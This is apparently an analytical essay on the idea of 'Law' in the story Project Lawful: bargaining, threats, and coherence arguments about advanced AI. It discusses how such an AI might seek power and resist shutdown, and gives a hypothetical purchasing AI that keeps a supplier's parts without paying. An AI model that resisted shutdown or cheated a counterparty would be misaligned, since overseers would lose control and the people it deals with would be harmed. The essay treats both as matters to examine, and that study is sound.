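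Keltham's answer comes from a lesson for dath ilani children, who play with twelve jellychips. With $10 to split, the responder accepts any offer of $5 or more. The responder accepts a lower offer with probability a little below 5 ÷ (10 − offer), so the proposer expects slightly less than $5. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, that probability is just under 5/6. At 83%, the offer is worth $4.98 on average to the proposer and $3.32 to the responder. Refusing every offer below $5 would also discourage low offers, but then two people whose ideas of fairness differed by a cent could end up with nothing. In a passage that *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a LessWrong essay, adapts from the story, the aim is explicitly not retaliation, since a low offer may be an honest mistake.

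The same calculation applies to threats of harm. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other, and a fair arrangement is worth 2 to each. One vows never to swerve, which is worth 5 to him if the other swerves and −100 if they crash. Even if the other swerves 97% of the time, the vow is worth less to him than the fair arrangement. If he lost only 1 in a crash, the other would have to refuse to swerve at least half the time to make the vow no better than the fair arrangement. Resisting a threat is therefore much more dangerous when the person making it loses little by carrying it out.

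People in experiments punish low offers more severely than the rule requires. In results Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted $4 offers 79% of the time and $3 offers 45% of the time, so proposers averaged $4.74 when they offered $4 and $3.15 when they offered $3. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking accepted $4 about 92% of the time. Against them, a proposer would average $5.52 by offering $4 and only $4.95 by offering $5, which gave proposers a reason to make slightly unfair offers. People are far more willing to accept $2 when they know that the experimenter didn't let the proposer offer more. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that they care about how their answers influence proposers, not just about how uneven the split is.

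*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use a version of this at work. The author told a manager the chance of staying in the job after each performance rating: 100% for the best, 90% for average, 70% for below average and 50% for a formal improvement plan. The rating was average, and the author rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The manager didn't see the roll, so the arrangement still relied on trust. Another reader warned that in most workplaces this would look like a nasty game.

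Refusing $4 also looks like a threat. It leaves both players worse off, and the responder does it only to influence what proposers offer, which is roughly what game theorists mean by a threat. Some of the story's readers suggest asking whether an act would still make sense if nobody changed their behaviour because of it. Repossessing a house passes this test because the lender gets the house. Crucifying tax evaders, as happens in Golarion, fails because the state gains nothing unless it frightens other people into paying. But refusing $4 also fails. To count crucifixion as a threat and the refusal as legitimate, dath ilan has to say that the responder is only preventing the proposer from taking more than a fair share. The definition of a threat then depends on the definition of fairness, whose conditions are disputed.

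Honest people can disagree about what is fair. In another of the children's puzzles, two players earn twelve jellychips together, but one has to work harder. Suppose Aylick needs three chips to make up for the effort and Brogue needs one. The children suggest dividing the chips in proportion to effort, nine to three. Under the Shapley value, each player gets enough chips to make up for their effort plus half of the remaining eight, so the split is seven to five. If Aylick proposes nine to three and Brogue believes in seven to five, Brogue should accept with probability just under 7/9. They will lose all twelve chips more than a fifth of the time, even though neither is trying to cheat.

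The problem is worse when the players are dividing utility, because utility has no fixed units and an even split is undefined without some further convention. Yudkowsky accepts that his rule will sometimes waste value. He proposed it after Stuart Armstrong, another researcher, proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid all waste and give agents no reason to misstate their utility functions.

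A proposer might announce that they committed to offering $1 before learning who the responder was, so refusing can't change anything. Yudkowsky thinks the responder should ignore the timing and accept with the usual probability, just under 5/9. A proposer who foresees this has no reason to make the commitment. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a robot programmed to reject anything below $9. In his view, someone who thinks the robot was designed to make that demand should offer it $9 at most 55% of the time. A field with a poor harvest is different, because nobody made it poor to get anything out of the farmer.

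But the proposer can reason the same way. If responders should ignore commitments that proposers make in order to influence them, proposers can likewise ignore the responder's acceptance rule and keep offering $1. Each side wants the other to adapt to its policy, and Yudkowsky concedes in his entry that nobody has derived a solution from first principles. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident. That seems right, because the acceptance rule removes the reward for making unfair demands of someone known to follow it, but doesn't explain why both sides would settle on the same idea of fairness.

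The gods of Golarion have settled most of this among themselves. Several of them could destroy the world, but none can profit by threatening to, because the others don't give in to extortion. They will make concessions only to someone who would truly prefer destruction to the way things are. Late in the story, Keltham comes to prefer destruction because so many people end up in Hell, and he sets out to gain the power to destroy the world. Nethys, the god of knowledge, wants him to succeed but must be very careful about helping. If Keltham owed his success to Nethys, the other gods would treat his demands as a threat from Nethys and refuse to negotiate.

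Keltham has to be just as careful with his own mind. In *the meeting of their minds*, he and Carissa Sevar, a Chelish wizard, use magic to read each other's thoughts. She learns that while he was deciding on his plan, he didn't try to dull his grief at the thought of killing everyone. Pharasma, the goddess who created this universe, might have taken any such attempt as a sign that he was remaking himself into a better extortionist. By now he has stopped feeling the grief, but he is ready to feel it again when doing so might affect how Pharasma judges his demands. The precautions work, and the gods agree to shut down Hell.

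The plot is clever, but Project Lawful sets it in a world where it could work. The driver in the desert has to guess what the traveller will do, whereas Golarion's gods have ways to check whether someone means what they say. Functional decision theory does best when agents can check each other's intentions, so Keltham's success is weak evidence that it would work for agents who can't see into each other's minds. Even Keltham worries that his earlier self might have expected Pharasma to give way, and might have backed out if she hadn't. In that case his plan would have been a threat, and without magic Carissa would have had only his word that it wasn't.

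## How LessWrong uses the term, and what it is taken to predict about AI

Readers began using the word "Law" outside the story while its authors were still writing it. David Udell's *Insights from Dath Ilan* (2022) is a series of ten posts for people who want the story's lessons about reasoning but don't plan to read it. Its subjects include utility functions, the rule of law in dath ilan, and corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The posts scored between 1 and 23 in readers' votes. Another reader offered $300 to anyone whose essay of this kind scored 100 within the year, but later lost enthusiasm for the idea.

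The term doesn't seem to have spread far beyond people who know the story. One LessWrong user, worried about coordination failures, hoped to raise "the average Lawfulness among humans". They suggested writing a textbook, since people had mostly picked up the ideas from glowfic, and explained what Coordination meant "in planecrash terms".

### What readers mean by "Lawful"

The same user also suggested gene therapy to make people more intelligent, so "Lawfulness" here is close to general competence. Another reader came to use "Law" to mean a combination of honour, honesty and trustworthiness after reading a lot of lintamande's glowfic.

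Keltham's lectures give some support to both uses. Consistent preferences help an agent avoid waste, and an agent whose choices others can predict often does better by keeping its promises. But both claims hold only under certain conditions, which are easy to forget when one word covers both uses.

An AI can be "Lawful" in the sense of having consistent preferences without being "Lawful" in the sense of being trustworthy. The argument that capable AI systems will be Lawful, and will therefore keep their promises because Lawful agents do, switches from the first sense to the second. For example, suppose an AI buys parts for a factory and cares only about the factory's profits. It orders $10,000 of parts on credit from a supplier it will never deal with again. The supplier can't predict whether the AI will pay and can't make it pay, so the AI keeps both the parts and the money. Its preferences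 are consistent, and nobody could run a money pump on it. Under functional decision theory, it would have a reason to pay only if the supplier had delivered the parts because of a good enough prediction that it would pay.

### Learning Law from a story

*Project Lawful* reached about 1.8 million words, and many people who wanted its ideas gave up. One reader abandoned it about four times, partly because it has no chapters to suggest a stopping place. Another had loved Yudkowsky's earlier novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, but couldn't finish the first page of this one, and found the number of technical terms unpleasant despite understanding them all. A third, who had read perhaps 15% of it, said every long stretch made them want to read a textbook instead.

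Its defenders reply that a textbook would lose something, because readers learn these lessons by watching characters try to apply them, sometimes fail, and deal with the results. Watching characters may well help readers learn to use an idea, but it is a poor way to find out whether the idea is correct.

In one scene, Keltham argues that if someone threatens to break your arm unless you hand over your shoes, you should fight back, even though a broken arm is worse than losing your shoes. One reader first thought the authors had deliberately made Keltham wrong here, because he hadn't noticed that he was no longer in dath ilan, which has worked hard to create a society where robbers expect resistance. Much further into the story, the same reader decided that the authors meant the principle seriously.

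Whether fighting back is good advice depends on how robbers respond. Suppose a broken arm is as bad as losing 100 pairs of shoes, and someone who always gives in will lose ten pairs over a lifetime. Fighting back is then better only if the lifetime chance of a broken arm is below one in ten, assuming nobody breaks an arm more than once. Golarion is fictional, so the story's authors decide how robbers there respond.

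One admiring reviewer makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's philosophy as a whole. Many of its parts come with proofs, which can make its forecasts seem proven too, but the reviewer thinks the philosophy is more like a theory in macroeconomics than one in physics. The forecast that matters most to Yudkowsky is about advanced AI.

### The prediction

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky's interim answer to what a very advanced AI would look like is that, "by default and barring special cases", it will look to people like an expected-utility maximiser. An AI much more intelligent than people should be able to notice any weakness in itself that they can notice, such as circular preferences that let them run a money pump on it. It will then fix the weakness, unless the fix would use more resources than it saves.

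People who make this argument usually also expect such an AI to seek power and resources and to resist being shut down, as *There are no coherence theorems* describes. A machine whose goal is to cure as many patients as possible can cure more with more money, and none once someone switches it off. If its goals differ even slightly from what people want, it may become a dangerous opponent.

Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the subject in online conversations in 2021. Ngo, an AI researcher, thought that an AI trained only to prove theorems could become far better at it than any human without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that people who expect this underestimate how much different skills have in common. He argued that training a system to drive red cars very well also makes it nearly able to drive blue ones, and that the skills for deep mathematics might likewise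 overlap with those for manipulating people.

He allowed that an AI might prove one very hard theorem by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. Success in mathematics therefore wouldn't settle the argument by itself, because both men thought it was possible but disagreed about what else would come with it.

In a later conversation, Ngo asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky replied with a forecast that a large neural network trained until it solves many new kinds of problem will tend to give weights to outcomes and to the possible paths towards them, and roughly multiply the two when dividing limited resources among competing plans.

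Ngo wanted predictions that people had already checked. Yudkowsky answered that the theory predicts very ordinary things, such as that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops someone from making money one way, they will look for another. Ngo thought a deep theory should also predict things nobody expected. Probability theory does this through the central limit theorem, which explains why the sum of many small independent influences tends to follow a bell curve.

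Ngo's demand seems reasonable, because Yudkowsky's everyday examples don't distinguish his theory from weaker ones. Keltham's trader, who has no exact price for a banana, would also look for a way around a regulation. To support the stronger theory, Yudkowsky needed a case where an agent with a utility function would behave differently from one that merely wants things and plans how to get them.

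Yudkowsky didn't treat the forecast as certain. He told Ngo that if the question were about thermodynamics, he would say that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. With AI, he was prepared to say how things looked and to watch for surprises. This position is weaker than his comparison between Law and Carnot's limit on heat engines might suggest, because Carnot's limit applies to every engine, while the forecast about AI also depends on what kinds of minds people build.

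Ngo had earlier explained his doubts by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but no short equation gives an animal's fitness, because it depends on almost everything about the animal and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness, so a simple theory of ideal reasoning might reveal little about real minds. He has since come to hold a view close to the one he was criticising.

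### Shah's twitching robot

In the dispute over completeness, Thornley objected that a sensible agent might not have a utility function. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) makes a different objection, which applies even if every superintelligent AI looks like an expected-utility maximiser. Shah points out that every possible way of behaving maximises some utility function, so we can't predict what an AI will do just from knowing that it maximises one.

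His simplest example is a robot that constantly twitches. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* be the robot's next action. Then define its utility at each moment as follows:

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

Over 100 moments, the robot scores 100. If it had done anything else even once, it would have scored 99 or less. By this measure it is a perfect maximiser, but it isn't trying to gain power or do anything else that people would recognise as a goal.

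The same method can justify paying a penny to go round in a circle of pizza toppings. The person may have wanted exactly that sequence of slices and thought it was worth a penny. This works because the utility function covers the whole history. If it covered only the final slice and the number of pennies left, the penny would be a pure loss.

People have preferences about histories, so it would be a mistake to rule them out altogether. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives the example of a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. The tourist is back where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted to spend some time in Paris.

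Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent robot just to twitch. He thinks people may well build AI systems with goals, but that is a prediction about people and their methods, which the theorems don't establish. The fear that a slightly wrong utility function could be disastrous also usually assumes an AI that has a broad goal and has got some important part of it wrong. Nothing terrible follows from a function whose slight error is to approve of one history in which somebody stubs a toe.

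### Grace's reply

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but argues that coherence can still make some behaviour more likely. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy sitting there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other choose. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is more likely to drive away, because its passengers have a disagreement to resolve.

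An AI can have a similar internal conflict. In another of Grace's examples, an assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner pays $6 a week for no more than the original $5 would have bought, wasting $52 a year. Using Shah's method, one could describe this as exactly what the assistant wanted. But if the assistant actually wants its owner to have both gym access and money, and has compared them inconsistently, then it has a reason to fix this, as do its owner and the company that made it. A rival assistant without the fault might also replace it.

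Grace expects such changes to make AI more goal-directed. An assistant that stops wasting money on gym upgrades will probably pursue gym access and savings more effectively. It is unlikely to develop a new desire for the exact sequence of purchases it used to make. But she doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans still have inconsistent preferences about gambles after hundreds of thousands of years, although designers might be able to correct a machine much faster.

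Grace's argument works better for the gym than for her example of a creature that doesn't mind whether it buys a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. She expects the creature to settle on a single price of about twelve. This is the same case as Keltham's trader. If the creature follows Thornley's policy for avoiding money pumps, nobody can make it lose balls for nothing, so the pressure Grace describes may give it no reason to settle on one price.

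Yudkowsky's side can also appeal to how companies train AI. In reinforcement learning, a program gives a model points for its results and adjusts the model to earn more of them. Suppose a delivery robot starts with 100 points and loses one for each step. A direct route of 10 steps leaves it with 90 points, while the same route with a four-step loop leaves it with 86. Training will tend to remove the loop, along with any preference the robot has for loops.

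This is a good reason to expect trained systems to pursue outcomes, and in practice it answers Shah's example of the twitching robot. But the argument now depends on how points are awarded. Training removes waste that loses the robot points in situations it has encountered. A loop could survive if it loses no points, or if the robot would make it only in a city it has never visited.

### What the tests measure

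In 2026 researchers in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic published *The Hot Mess of AI*, which reported that larger models were more "incoherent" than smaller ones in several settings. They suggested that future AI failures might look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. For example, a model running a nuclear power station might get distracted by French poetry and cause a meltdown.

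The researchers separated a model's errors into bias, which stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance, which changes between attempts. They defined incoherence as variance's share of the total error. Suppose a small model has 0.30 units of error from bias and 0.10 from variance, and a large one has 0.02 and 0.03. Incoherence rises from 25% to 60%, although the large model's total error is an eighth of the small one's and its answers vary less.

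*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that this measure reveals little about whether a model will pursue dangerous goals. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything has no variance, so it counts as perfectly coherent. The critique also disputes the paper's summary of its results, since incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew in most experiments. In one family of models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, incoherence fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

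One of the exceptions came from an experiment in which models learned to copy the steps of a simple optimisation program. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. But the small models' bias came from being unable to follow the program, which is different from being able to follow it but pursuing a different goal. The critique does accept that the paper could fairly have reported that incoherence rose as tasks got longer.

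One of the paper's authors agreed with some of these complaints, saying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what the team had measured and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligent AI. The team planned to revise the paper and its blog post.

Keltham uses coherence in yet another sense, in which variance matters only when it makes a model work against its own preferences. A model that always pays a penny to go round the circle of pizza toppings has no variance, because it behaves identically on every attempt, but its preferences are clearly incoherent. A model that doesn't care which of two equally good routes it takes might choose at random without breaking any Law. The paper measured errors against answers the researchers had chosen, rather than against the model's own preferences.

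A commenter on the critique suggested separating two other ideas that people call coherence. "Relative coherence" is how well the parts of a system work together compared with how well they could. "Absolute coherence" is the ability to combine many things in pursuit of a task. Google is probably worse coordinated for its size than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can do far more. An AI could likewise become more dangerous by gaining absolute coherence, even as its relative coherence fell.

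*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, comes closer to testing what Keltham teaches. The researchers asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models chose more consistently. These choices can reveal circular preferences, but a model forced to pick will answer even when it has no preference. A researcher could distinguish exact indifference from one of Thornley's preferential gaps by adding a dollar to one option and asking again.
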